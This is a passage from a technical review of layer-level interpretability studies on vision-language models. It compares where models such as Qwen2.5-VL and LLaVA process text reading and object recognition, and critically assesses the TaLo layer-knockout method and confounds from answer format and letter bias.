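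| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, OCRBench | 77.8 | 56.4 (4) | 17.9 (8) | 2.5 (16) | 2.3 (20) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MMMU | 46.3 | 46.9 (4) | 46.5 (8) | 46.2 (16) | 45.2 (20) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OCRBench | 82.2 | 76.3 (4) | 5.5 (8) | 3.7 (12) | 2.3 (18) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU | 50.7 | 50.8 (4) | 50.6 (8) | 50.2 (12) | 45.8 (18) |

Subtracting neighbouring entries shows where text reading still depends on the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, dropping the image tokens at layers 24 to 27 lowers the score by 5.9 points. Dropping them at layers 20 to 23 as well lowers it by another 70.8 points, which agrees with the swapping peak at layer 22. The main losses come from layers 28 to 35 in the 36-layer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and from layers 16 to 23 in the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B. So text reading ends earlier in this LLaVA model than in the two Qwen models, even as a fraction of depth.

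The order of the abilities is more consistent across models than their exact positions. Removing image tokens from the last 16 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B cuts its text-reading score by more than two thirds. Accuracy on CV-Bench, which includes many spatial questions, drops only from 56.2% to 53.7%. The score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, slips from 86.4 to 86.0, but it falls to 38.1 when the tokens are removed from the last 24 layers. The two Qwen models and LLaVA-1.5-13B also lose text reading well before object recognition as image tokens are removed from more layers.

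Because the removal is cumulative, it identifies the last range of layers in which a task needs the image. A model might begin to recognise letters at layer 10 and finish at layer 22, but the table would show only the later stage.

The MMMU rows are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues conclude that MMMU doesn't depend on the layers specialised for particular visual functions. The models may get everything they need from the picture early on, or they may answer many of the questions from the text alone. Shi and colleagues suspected text-only answering in two parts of CV-Bench, on distance and spatial relations, where accuracy held up even after heavy dropping. Testing the models on MMMU without images would help to distinguish the two explanations.

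### Where an answer draws on the image and where knowledge is stored

Suppose a model is answering a question about a photograph of a Rue de Rivoli sign, and a researcher replaces the image tokens at layer 22 with those from a photograph of a Rue de Rennes sign. If the answer changes to "Rue de Rennes", the new name came from the second photograph, not from the weights of layer 22. The swap shows that the answer depends on the image tokens at this layer, but it doesn't show which earlier computation made the lettering readable or where the model stores information about letters.

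*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that much of the visual processing is complete before the first backbone layer. Each of its 70 test images fitted an object or a short piece of text into a single image patch, so that one token had to carry all the information about it. Models could read some short strings from one token, including the four-letter word "Jack", but often failed on strings that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, such as "gb". The model also gave the right colour and number for five of the six objects it recognised correctly.

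Fan and colleagues also trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which the backbone's attention or MLP parts could not update the image tokens, though text positions could still attend to them. The average score on text-reading benchmarks fell only from 36.9 to 35.4 in either case. Removing attention between image tokens had a much larger effect on tasks that required locating a described object, where the score fell from 54.0 to 37.2. Apparently, the backbone has to update the image tokens to locate objects, but text reading depends little on those updates. Training let these models adapt to the missing updates, so the result doesn't show how an ordinary LLaVA uses them.

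This is consistent with a late peak for text reading, because the image tokens can carry the lettering from the start until the model uses it to answer at layer 22.

The swaps may also miss part of the transfer. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found two routes by which visual information reaches an answer. On the direct route, it stays in the image tokens until it moves to the final token at a later layer. On the other, it passes through text tokens first. Shi and colleagues describe swapping the image vectors during decoding, after the model has processed the question together with the original picture. Any information from that picture already in the question's tokens would survive the swap. The measured peaks would then mostly reflect the direct route, and could make visual processing look later than it is.

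### Vision and reasoning under different tests

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, studied which abilities reinforcement learning improves in VLMs. They first mapped Qwen2.5-VL-7B before this training, dividing its 28 layers into early (0 to 9), middle (10 to 18) and late (19 to 27) regions.

For vision, they swapped image tokens between the same kinds of paired pictures that Shi and colleagues had used. They placed simple recognition in the early region, and text reading, counting and grounding in the early and middle regions. For reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time while the model solved text-only mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH500, and found that the late region mattered most.

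The contrast between early vision and late reasoning rests on two different tests, because Li and colleagues swapped image tokens for visual questions but skipped layers for text-only reasoning problems. Swapping image tokens affects only what the model takes from the picture, so it can't detect what a layer does with text. Skipping a layer also removes everything that layer does to the question and the partly written answer. If they had skipped layers on visual questions as well, the late region might have mattered for those too. They had a reason to use different methods, since text-only problems have no image tokens to swap, but we can't tell from the results whether the contrast comes from the abilities or from the tests.

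Chen and colleagues applied one intervention, the $1/N$ test, to both abilities and found early-to-middle layers important for both. Their mathematical questions came with images, though, so this result doesn't settle the matter either. A fairer comparison would skip each layer in turn and test the model on text-only mathematics, simple visual questions, and simple text questions that need no calculation.

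Another complication is that Li and colleagues limited each answer to 128 tokens, which is short for a worked solution to a competition problem. If skipping a late layer made the model wordier, it could reach the limit before finishing and get the question wrong even if its reasoning was intact.

Li and colleagues' placement of text reading in the early and middle layers also seems to conflict with the peak that Shi and colleagues found at layer 22, a late layer of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Differences in the swapping procedures may explain this. Shi and colleagues changed the stored image vectors at one layer and kept the original picture at every other layer. Li and colleagues describe replacing the image tokens' vectors at one layer and letting the computation continue, in which case the second picture would also supply all the later layers. A swap at layer 5 would then change the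 answer even if the model took the lettering from the image only at layer 22. Sensitivity would extend from the input up to the last layer where the model uses the picture, so text reading would appear to involve early and middle layers.

Li and colleagues call their regions a coarse frame of reference. They note that a sensitive layer is necessary for the ability under the intervention, but may not be solely responsible for it.

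### Replacing image computation with averages

Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, used mean patching to find which layers need to process the specific input image. They averaged the outputs of every attention and MLP matrix over 100 examples, separately for image and text positions. Then they replaced the real outputs with these averages and measured accuracy on 100 other examples.

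The experiment patched layers in two cumulative sweeps. The forward sweep patched layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on towards the output. The backward sweep started with the last layer and extended towards the input. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two sizes of LLaVA-Next, and the questions tested object recognition (POPE), spatial relations (WhatsUp) and school science (ScienceQA).

Replacing the values at image positions with averages often had little effect on accuracy, even across many early layers or many late ones. Accuracy dropped sharply when the replacement extended from either end into the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the sensitive layers were roughly 14 to 21 of 36.

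Patching the early layers with averages at the image positions leaves the original image vectors in the residual stream, where later layers can still use them. At the patched layers, text positions that attend to the image receive the same average content from every image position. The forward sweep therefore suggests that the transfer from image to text need not start before about layer 14, and the backward sweep suggests that it is mostly complete by about layer 21. Chowdhury and colleagues similarly interpret this band as where visual information enters the text representations.

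Cumulative sweeps can produce a band in the middle even when no layer matters more than the others. If each patched layer in a 36-layer model did equal damage, and accuracy became unacceptable after 14 of them, the forward sweep would stop after patching layers 0 to 13 and the backward sweep after patching layers 22 to 35. That would leave layers 14 to 21, the same band that was reported.

Shi and colleagues' results from dropping image tokens in the same model count against this explanation. Removing the tokens from layer 20 onwards lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's POPE score only from 87.0 to 82.7, but removing them four layers earlier, from layer 16 onwards, lowered it to 19.4. Two different interventions therefore suggest that the same part of the model is important for recognising objects.

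Late layers generally hardly need the image, but text reading is an exception. When Chowdhury and colleagues later chose layers for pruning at their strictest tolerance, they could cut about 36% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's computation on POPE but only 3% on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. Shi and colleagues likewise found large losses on OCRBench when they dropped image tokens at the end of the same model.

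Patching text positions with averages hurt performance across much of the network. The averages erase what distinguishes one question from another, along with any visual information the text tokens have picked up. The damage on POPE shows that late layers can matter a great deal even for simple questions about whether an object is present, so a loss after skipping a late layer isn't specific evidence of reasoning.

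When Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the forward sweep with zeros or random noise instead of mean values at the image positions, accuracy fell sooner, especially on ScienceQA. Early layers can therefore look important under zeroing but dispensable under mean patching. This might explain part of the early-layer sensitivity in Chen and colleagues' $1/N$ test, although that test also altered the text positions.

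Fan and colleagues offer independent evidence that image tokens need little processing in the first few layers. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which these tokens entered the backbone at layer 4, 5 or 6. These versions had average scores between 52.9 and 53.3, slightly above the original model's 52.7.

### Text reading across architectures and datasets

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for text reading in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used image-editing software to paint over the text in photographs containing signs, labels or screens. For each layer, they subtracted the model's activations on the edited photograph from those on the original. They then used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which these differences varied most.

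If $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are these directions, each of length 1, the intervention changes every vector $h$ at the chosen layer to

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot p_i)\, p_i$$

The intervention deletes the part of the residual stream that lies along the text-related directions and leaves the rest. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it reduced text-reading accuracy by up to 69.6 points. Removing directions that Steinberg and Gal derived by painting over regions without text lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the effect doesn't come from the editing itself.

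The depth of the most sensitive layers varied between models. On the original photographs, they were around layers 16 to 20 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B and at layer 17 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Phi-4-multimodal was most sensitive around layers 3 to 9 of 32, and InternVL3.5-4B at layers 2 and 3 of 36. Qwen3-VL-2B had two sensitive regions, around layers 8 to 10 and layers 25 and 26 of 28.

Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to how the models receive images. Qwen3-VL adds image features at several early layers, which might allow it to postpone text reading. Phi-4 and InternVL receive all of theirs at the input, which might force them to process text sooner. But the models also differ in training data and language backbones, and the Qwen3-VL family is the only one of them that adds image features at several layers. The models that Shi and colleagues tested, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, also receive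 all their image tokens at the input, yet they still need those tokens for text reading well past the middle layers.

The most sensitive layer also changed when Steinberg and Gal applied the same directions to two other datasets. OCRBench covers varied kinds of text, and InfoVQA consists of infographics. Each cell gives the layer with the largest drop and the size of that drop in percentage points.

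| Model | Original photographs | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | layer 18 (69.6) | layer 30 (30.8) | layer 4 (22.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | layer 26 (62.4) | layer 26 (20.0) | layer 26 (72.0) |
| Phi-4-multimodal | layer 8 (44.3) | layer 1 (4.0) | layer 10 (18.0) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | layer 2 (75.3) | layer 2 (69.0) | layer 17 (29.0) |

Steinberg and Gal suggest that the architecture sets a broad band and the dataset moves the peak within it. But for Qwen3-VL-4B, the peak moves from layer 4 to layer 30, far outside the band of layers 16 to 20. Some of these drops are small, and the directions came from a different dataset, so the exact peak layers deserve less weight than those for the large drops in the first column. Even so, a single depth doesn't describe text reading in this model well.

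This intervention may produce an early peak even when the answer draws on the image later, because the deletion affects image positions as well as text positions. If it removes the lettering from the image tokens at layer 2, the model can't retrieve it at layer 20, even if that is where it would normally do so. Swapping tokens at only one layer would reveal the later retrieval.

InternVL's results give some support to this possibility. Removing one direction at layer 2 lowered text reading by 68.0 points, but it also cut accuracy on a spatial benchmark from 69.2% to 25.0%. As a control, Steinberg and Gal removed five directions across layers 19 to 22. This lowered text reading by 73.2 points, while the spatial score fell only to 65.5% and counting hardly changed. By this measure, the damage most specific to text reading occurs near the middle of InternVL, despite its early peak.

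In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing five directions across layers 17 to 19 cut text reading by 56.2 points and left other abilities mostly intact. Spatial accuracy fell by 2 points and counting rose by 4.3. The gains in counting are uncertain because the paper's two lists of results disagree. For removal at layer 19 alone, one list implies a gain of 4.8 points and the other gives 0.2.

Steinberg and Gal also ranked the 720 attention heads of Qwen3-VL-4B by how strongly they attend to text regions compared with the background. Zeroing the top 93, most of them in layers 17 to 24, lowered text-reading scores by 8.2 points, compared with an average of 2.1 for random sets of the same size. The layers agree with the other test, but the effect is small. Selecting heads by their attention to text apparently misses much of what the model needs to read it.

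### The locations side by side

The table combines the main results. The layer ranges for dropping come from the differences between successive steps.

| Study | Model | Intervention | Ability | Most sensitive depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-Next 8B | LLaMA's parameters | General visual questions | Early layers |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-Next merged with a mathematics model | LLaVA-Next's parameters | Mathematics with images | Middle to late layers |
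| Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-Next 8B | Weights of $1/N$ | Both kinds of question | Early to middle layers |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, InstructBLIP-7B | Restoring original activations | Objects; attributes and relations | Layers 5–10; 9–15 |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | Token swapping at one layer | Recognition; counting; grounding; text | Layers 0–10; 12; 18; 22 |
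| Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B (36 layers) | Cumulative token dropping | Object presence; text | Layers 16–19; 28–35 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | Token swapping | Recognition; text, counting and grounding | First third; first two thirds |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | Layer skipping | Text-only mathematics | Last third |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B (36 layers) | Mean patching of image positions | Several kinds of visual question | Layers 14–21 |
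| Steinberg and Gal | Qwen3-VL-4B (36 layers) | Removing text directions | Text | Layer 18, 30 or 4, by dataset |
| Steinberg and Gal | InternVL3.5-4B (36 layers) | Removing text directions | Text | Layer 2 or 17, by dataset |

The best-supported finding across studies is that recognising objects generally depends on earlier layers than finer visual tasks do, when one method is applied to several visual abilities in the same model. Shi and colleagues found this with both swapping and dropping, and Wang and colleagues found it with restored activations. The studies also tend to agree that models need little image information in their last layers to recognise objects, although some models still need it there to read text.

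The depth of text reading varies across the maps, from layer 2 of 36 to beyond layer 28 of 36. The evidence that reasoning sits in late layers is weaker than the evidence about vision. It comes from an ability that a merge had added, and from a test that removed whole layers and measured performance on text-only problems. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the late region where Li and colleagues place reasoning also contains the layer where Shi and colleagues found the peak for reading a printed word.

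## What it means to call a layer interfering

A positive score on a heatmap describes how one altered model did on one set of questions. In the invented grid, a net gain of two questions was enough to call layer 4 interfering. People who use the word may be making any of three claims:

- Accuracy rose on the questions tested. This is an observed gain, and a single heatmap cell is enough to establish it.
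- Accuracy also rises on new questions of the same kind, which makes it a reliable gain. To show this, researchers have to choose the layer on one set of questions and test it on another set that influenced neither the choice of layer nor the choice of task.
- The layer adds something to the residual stream that works against the task. This is a conflict. Showing it takes a reliable gain, plus evidence of what the layer adds and how that leads to wrong answers.

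Liu and colleagues use "interfering" for both the weakest and the strongest claim about a layer. They infer that a layer was hindering a task whenever accuracy rises without it, but they also define interfering layers as components whose knowledge conflicts with the task.

### How TaLo chooses a layer

To turn observed gains into reliable ones, Liu and colleagues propose a procedure called TaLo (Task-Adaptive Layer Knockout). It picks one layer per task and disables it for all later questions of that task:

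1. Set aside 10, 15 or 20 labelled questions from the task as a selection set.
2. Run the unaltered model on them. If it gets everything right, no layer can improve the score, so draw a new set.
3. Zero the attention part of each layer in turn and record the change in accuracy on the selection set.
4. Keep the layer with the largest positive gain.
5. Disable that layer and test the model on questions outside the selection set.

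In symbols, the chosen layer is

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell} \big[\text{Acc}(\mathcal{M}^{(\ell)}, D) - \text{Acc}(\mathcal{M}_{\text{base}}, D)\big]$$

where $D$ is the selection set and $\mathcal{M}^{(\ell)}$ is the model with layer $\ell$ disabled.

With ten questions, each correct answer is worth 10 points, so several of the 32 layers will often tie. When they do, or when no layer gives a gain, TaLo adds half the original number of questions and repeats the comparison. If that doesn't settle it, TaLo adds another quarter of the original number, so a selection set of 20 can grow to 35. If there is still no single best layer, TaLo takes the tied layer closest to the output.

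Liu and colleagues justify this last rule by citing research on pruning, the removal of parts that a model hardly needs. The rule is cautious if deep layers are the safest to remove, but TaLo may sometimes disable a layer because it does little rather than because it interferes. The main text gives a different rule for unclear cases, which is to leave the model alone unless one layer stands out significantly.

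The choice of layer could also depend on which questions are in the selection set. Liu and colleagues repeated the selection 50 times with resampled sets for two of MMStar's abilities, mathematics and instance reasoning. The choices were concentrated on a few layers, which differed between the two abilities. TaLo's choices are therefore not arbitrary, although a stable choice doesn't guarantee a gain on new questions.

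### The gains on held-out questions

The table shows the average change in accuracy on held-out questions, in percentage points, by size of selection set.

| Model | 10 questions | 15 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next 8B, 10 tasks | +3.91 | +5.36 | +2.74 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B, same 10 tasks | +1.67 | +1.39 | −0.34 |
| InternVL2 26B, 8 tasks | +3.16 | +2.43 | not reported |

The two models tested at all three selection-set sizes both did worst with the largest set, although a larger set should lead to a better choice of layer.

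Results for individual tasks are steadier in LLaVA-Next than in Qwen2-VL. Seven of LLaVA-Next's ten tasks improved at all three sizes, and instance reasoning gained 4.2, 4.3 and 4.3 points. Most of the held-out questions are probably the same each time, so these results are not independent. Qwen2-VL improved at all three sizes on only one task, reasoning about physical properties. Its average gain of 1.39 points comes entirely from the Maps task in ScienceQA, which rose by 16.6 points while the other nine tasks lost 0.3 points on average. With 20 selection questions, the gain on Maps was zero.

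The choice of tasks also makes the averages look better. Liu and colleagues say they left out tasks whose heatmaps were mostly blue, since there was no interference to remove, and focused on tasks where the model did poorly. The heatmaps cover the same benchmarks as the TaLo experiments, so they probably included many of the questions on which TaLo later succeeded. If so, the held-out questions influenced the choice of task, though not the choice of layer, and the averages overstate the gain to expect on a task picked in advance.

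Liu and colleagues also ran TaLo on all six MMStar abilities with LLaVA-Next, using ten selection questions. The average gain was 0.32 points. Instance reasoning gained 3.8 points and mathematics gained 2.9, and these are the two MMStar abilities in the main results. Logical reasoning lost 3.8 points and coarse perception lost 2.9.

When Liu and colleagues set the weights to $1/N$ instead of zero, the average change over the same six abilities was −0.53, and the direction of the change differed for four of them. Instance reasoning went from a gain of 3.8 to a loss of 2.8. They conclude that the choice of layer matters more than the operation. If the two operations have nearly the same effect on the residual stream, as the algebra suggests, these reversals more likely come from TaLo choosing different layers on different small samples. The baseline accuracies differ slightly between the two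 runs, which suggests that the questions did too.

As a comparison, Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-Next on the same few examples using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They did this for mathematics and instance reasoning and averaged the results over the three sizes:

| MMStar ability | Unaltered | LoRA | TaLo | Time for LoRA | Time for TaLo |
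|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30.50% | 32.15% | 33.34% | 258 s | 210 s |
| Instance reasoning | 54.04% | 55.60% | 58.30% | 299 s | 201 s |

TaLo did better than LoRA on both abilities. The paper says methods like LoRA often fail to beat the unaltered model with so little data, but LoRA beat it in all six comparisons. In mathematics, LoRA improved steadily with more examples and came within a point of TaLo with 20. These are again the two MMStar abilities on which TaLo did best, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better on an average task.

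If several layers interfered with a task independently, disabling two of them should help more than disabling one. Liu and colleagues tested this by disabling each other layer along with the one TaLo had chosen. For two of the six MMStar abilities, they found no second layer to disable. For the other four, disabling a second layer never improved the held-out result, and in mathematics it turned a gain of about 3 points into a loss of 3.8. They conclude that interfering layers are rare and that layers depend on one another in complicated ways. The result would look much the same if the first choice were partly luck, since choosing a second layer using ten questions adds another chance to pick one that the model needs.

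Overall, the evidence for a reliable gain is fairly good for a few tasks in LLaVA-Next, especially instance reasoning, and weak for Qwen2-VL.

### The compromise hypothesis

Liu and colleagues offer a conjecture about why a trained layer might hurt. It has four steps:

1. A large model trains on many tasks at once, so each layer learns features that are a compromise between them.
2. The best compromise can be far from the best solution for a particular task.
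3. On such a task, the layer's features add noise or push the computation in the wrong direction.
4. Disabling the layer suppresses these features and brings the model closer to what would be best for that task.

The first two steps are plausible on general grounds. Let $L_t$ be the model's loss (its average error) on task $t$, and $w_t$ the weight of that task in training. If training reaches a minimum of the total loss, the gradients cancel:

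$$\sum_t w_t \nabla L_t(\theta) = 0$$

The individual gradients needn't be zero, so a small change to the weights could usually improve one task at the expense of others.

The fourth step needs more than this, because zeroing a layer is one specific change and a very large one. If $\theta_\ell$ stands for the attention weights of layer $\ell$, setting them to zero changes the loss on task $s$ by approximately

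$$-\,\theta_\ell \cdot \nabla_\ell L_s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_\ell^{\top} H_s\, \theta_\ell$$

where $H_s$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights. The first term can be negative, which would be an improvement. The second is usually a cost, and it grows with the square of the weights. A compromise in training makes the first term possible but doesn't make it large enough to outweigh the second. The hypothesis therefore explains why adjusting a layer could help a task, but leaves open why deleting its attention part would.

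Some evidence does point to real conflicts between tasks, such as LLaVA-Next's improvement at mathematics when Chen and colleagues restored LLaMA's parameters.

Liu and colleagues also found that tasks requiring similar abilities tend to have similar rows on the heatmap, as one would expect if layers served some abilities at the expense of others. One of their seven clusters contains arithmetic, algebra, geometry and mathematical word problems. However, these tasks all come from MathVista, which is scored differently from the other five benchmarks. The two tasks labelled "math" are in other clusters, one with image emotion and biology, the other with music and plant reproduction. Part of the similarity may therefore come from sharing a benchmark and scoring method rather than an ability.

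### Gains from removing layers in text-only models

Results from language models also bear on the hypothesis, because it isn't specific to images. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) removed whole layers from five text-only models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their procedure, TALE, tries removing each layer, deletes the one whose removal gives the highest accuracy on a validation set, and repeats this on the shorter model until accuracy falls too far.

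Removing a single layer from LLaMA 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on a hard subset of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, from 39% to 59%. Gains on science questions were much smaller, such as 1.6 points for the same model on ARC-Challenge. The validation sets had 500 to 1,500 questions, and the choice of layers became stable only above 500. TaLo uses just 10 to 20 questions.

Naim and colleagues tested the first step of the compromise hypothesis. They trained a transformer from scratch on a single task, predicting the values of a linear function from examples in the input, and expected this to remove the redundancy. Several layers were still redundant, and some lowered performance. A layer can therefore be harmful without compromising between different tasks, though this network may still have had to compromise between different linear functions.

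Their fine-tuning results allow another test. Fine-tuning a model on one task should shift any compromise towards that task, so removing layers should then help less. The table shows the results for LLaMA 3.1 8B on Winogrande (pronoun resolution), MMLU (general knowledge) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning).

| Task | Original model | After removing layers | Fine-tuned model | After removing layers |
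|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 53.83% | 56.67% | 85.00% | 86.74% |
| MMLU | 54.87% | 59.90% | 63.62% | 64.21% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.20% | 75.30% | 81.88% | 83.40% |

The gain from removing a layer shrinks after fine-tuning in all three cases, as the compromise hypothesis predicts. On MMLU, it falls from 5.0 points to 0.6. But fine-tuning also teaches a model the expected answer format, so the gain would also shrink if removing the layer had helped by correcting the format.

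### Changes in answer format and length

A model that can work out the right answer can still be marked wrong because its output puts the answer in the wrong form or never states it. An intervention that happens to fix this will appear to improve the model's ability.

This seems to have happened in closely related research. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) let a text-only model use a different sequence of layers for each question, skipping some and running others twice. A search tried many sequences and kept those that produced the correct answer. On the easiest of five levels of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 42.3% to 67.1% when the search could only skip layers, and to 92.4% when it could also repeat them. The researchers interpret this as reasoning capacity that the standard sequence leaves unused. Because the search checks every attempt against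 the correct answer, some sequences may have reached it by chance. The researchers also train a small network, called a router, to choose a sequence without knowing the answer.

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, reproduced most of the search results but found that the router had mainly been correcting the answer format. The original prompt asked for the final answer in a box and used the word ANSWER as a placeholder. On their own set of problems, the unaltered Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder in 43.8% of its replies, and Qwen2.5-3B gave no boxed answer in 99.5%. Adding one worked example to the prompt, the question "What is 1+1?" with its answer in a box, raised Qwen3-8B's score from 22.1% to 33.7% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 0.1% to 22.6%, without any change to the layers. With this prompt, the router's first choice was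 always the standard layer sequence, so it no longer improved the score.

One test by Westerhoff and colleagues closely resembles TaLo. For each difficulty level, they used separate questions to choose a single altered sequence, then applied it to 500 new questions. With the improved prompt, five of the six models did about as well as before or worse. Only Qwen3-32B clearly improved, for example from 16.6% to 33.5% at the second-hardest level. It improved because the altered model gave its answer before reaching the 50-token limit, not because it reasoned better.

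This is hard to reconcile with *TELL-TALE*, where all the models improved at mathematics after losing one to three early or middle layers. Qwen2.5-7B appears in both studies, and in the test with new questions its accuracy at the easiest level fell from 50.2% to 47.6%. The prompts and answer limits differ, so some of the mathematical gains in *TELL-TALE* may also come from fixing the format or length of answers. Format can't explain all of its results, because Naim and colleagues found similar gains on multiple-choice tasks that they scored by the probability the model assigned to each option, without having it write anything.

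Liu and colleagues compare LLaVA-Next's replies to three sample problems before and after disabling a layer. The unaltered model gives short answers, while the altered model tends to write out its working. In a problem about waiting times, the altered model writes the subtraction 14 − 17 = −3, where the unaltered model only states a rate of 7 minutes per month. Writing out the calculation may well have helped here.

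In the two geometry problems, the altered model gives its answer before explaining it, so the longer explanation can't have produced the choice. The explanations are also unsound. One applies Pythagoras' theorem to a triangle that the problem doesn't describe as right-angled, gets 8.944 and rounds it to the 9 among the options. The other sets the sum of two angles to 148 degrees and then concludes, without a valid step, that their difference is 32. A written explanation may not match the computation behind the answer, but these examples don't support the idea that disabling a layer let the model reason better about geometry.

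### Changes in the preferred answer letter

Disabling layers can also make a model favour one answer letter. Westerhoff and colleagues showed this with Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark whose questions have up to ten options. For 6,866 questions that the unaltered model got wrong, the search had found an altered layer sequence that gave the right answer. They reshuffled each question's options and ran the same sequences again.

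Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 17.7% after the answer options were reshuffled. Added difficulty from the reshuffling is unlikely to explain the fall, because the unaltered model's accuracy on the full benchmark barely changed (42.2% before and 41.9% after). Most of the altered sequences had evidently produced the right letter for one arrangement of the options without making the model better at answering the question.

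The model answered A to 74% of questions when it skipped layers 28 to 31, and C to 76% when it skipped layers 20 to 23. At least one of the router's five sequences was correct on 62.5% of held-out questions. With the unaltered model and four constant guesses (always A, always B, always C and always D), at least one answer was correct on 62.8%.

TaLo is less exposed to this problem because it chooses one layer for a whole task, whereas the search could choose a different sequence for every question. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, a model that always answers C scores only 25%. On a small task, though, C may be correct more often by chance, and a shift towards C would then raise the score.

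Letter preferences can also produce a reliable gain. Suppose the unaltered model picks A too often, and disabling layer 12 weakens this bias. The model will then do better on new questions too, and it would be fair to say that layer 12 conflicts with the task. But the conflict would come from the layer's effect on the choice of letter, not from anything it had learned about maps or geometry.

### Correct answers that later layers overwrite

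A model might also arrive at the right answer partway through and then lose it. Naim and colleagues looked for this by applying the model's output matrix to the vector at the last position after each layer $k$:

$$\hat{y}^{(k)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\, x_n^{(k)}\big)$$

This gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped at layer $k$. On many tasks, accuracy was higher at some intermediate layer than at the last one, so later layers had evidently replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

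If the conflict is overwriting, the harmful layer should come after the point where the right answer appears. This fits the finding in *TELL-TALE* that knowledge-based tasks gained more from removing later layers. In mathematics, however, LLaMA gained from removing layer 3, which is very early for a correct answer to have formed.

The same problem arises with the layers TaLo selected for LLaVA-Next. Liu and colleagues number the layers from 1 to 32 and report that TaLo selected layer 6 for mathematics, layer 11 for instance reasoning and layer 31 for science and technology. Overwriting is a natural explanation for layer 31 but an unlikely one for layer 6. An early layer could instead disturb information that later layers need to find the answer.

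### Better use of the picture or a disturbed model

Even a reliable gain doesn't show that the altered model makes better use of the image. Some tasks that improved had very low scores to begin with. In one TaLo run, Liu and colleagues raised LLaVA-Next's accuracy on a set of ScienceQA questions about the geography of the Americas from 10% to 30%. A model that scores 10%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, is often repeating the same kind of mistake, such as choosing a particular wrong option. Any disturbance that made its answers more random would raise the score towards 25%. The gain could even recur on new questions if the unaltered model made the same kind of mistake on them.

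Juanico and Atienza (2026) argue in *FLIP* that a change in behaviour after an intervention may reflect better use of visual evidence, general instability or damage, and that a single result can't distinguish these. They therefore vary the strength of an intervention and check whether the improvement behaves as a real one should.

The intervention acts on the final vector $z$, after the last normalisation and just before the model converts it into word scores. It raises every coordinate below a threshold $\vartheta$ to that threshold:

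$$\tilde{z} = \max(z, \vartheta)$$

Juanico and Atienza tested Qwen3-VL-4B on 7,056 pairs of a photograph and a type of object. In one prompt the model had to draw boxes around the objects, and in another it had to count them. They accept an improvement as task-related only if it meets four conditions:

- As the strength increases, there is first little change, then a limited range with better results, and finally a collapse.
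- The improvement in finding objects goes along with fewer counting errors.
- The improvement disappears when they scramble the features of the vector.
- A control task, with questions about left and right, doesn't improve in the same way.

The share of objects that the model found rose by 5.9 points with a threshold of 0 and fell by 53 points with a threshold of 1. The final vector met all four conditions. Applying the same operation to the output of individual backbone layers left the results near the baseline, made them collapse or improved them only partly, and no layer passed the full test. Matching the strength of the intervention at layers 8, 16 and 32 didn't change this.

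The second condition is less demanding than it sounds, because the statistical association between finding objects and counting them correctly is nearly the same at every threshold, including the one where the model collapses. The association may exist largely because some photographs are easier for both tasks. The intervention differs from zeroing attention, so the failure of the individual layers doesn't mean that TaLo's gains are spurious.

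Heatmaps show each layer in only two states, fully on and fully off. Researchers could learn more by multiplying a layer's attention output by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 before removing it completely. If accuracy rises smoothly on the task as the output shrinks, but not on a control task, a conflict becomes more plausible. A jump in accuracy only when the output reaches zero would look more like instability.

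### Interference in individual attention heads

A whole layer's score may combine the effects of attention heads that help, hurt or do nothing. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, measured heads separately in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and in InternVL-3.5 8B.

They used pairs of images that were identical except that one contained an object and the other had the object painted out. The model processed the image without the object, but one head received the activations it had produced for the image with the object. They then measured the model's perplexity on the correct answer, which is lower the more probable the model considers that answer. The mediation fraction is

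$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{with}}}$$

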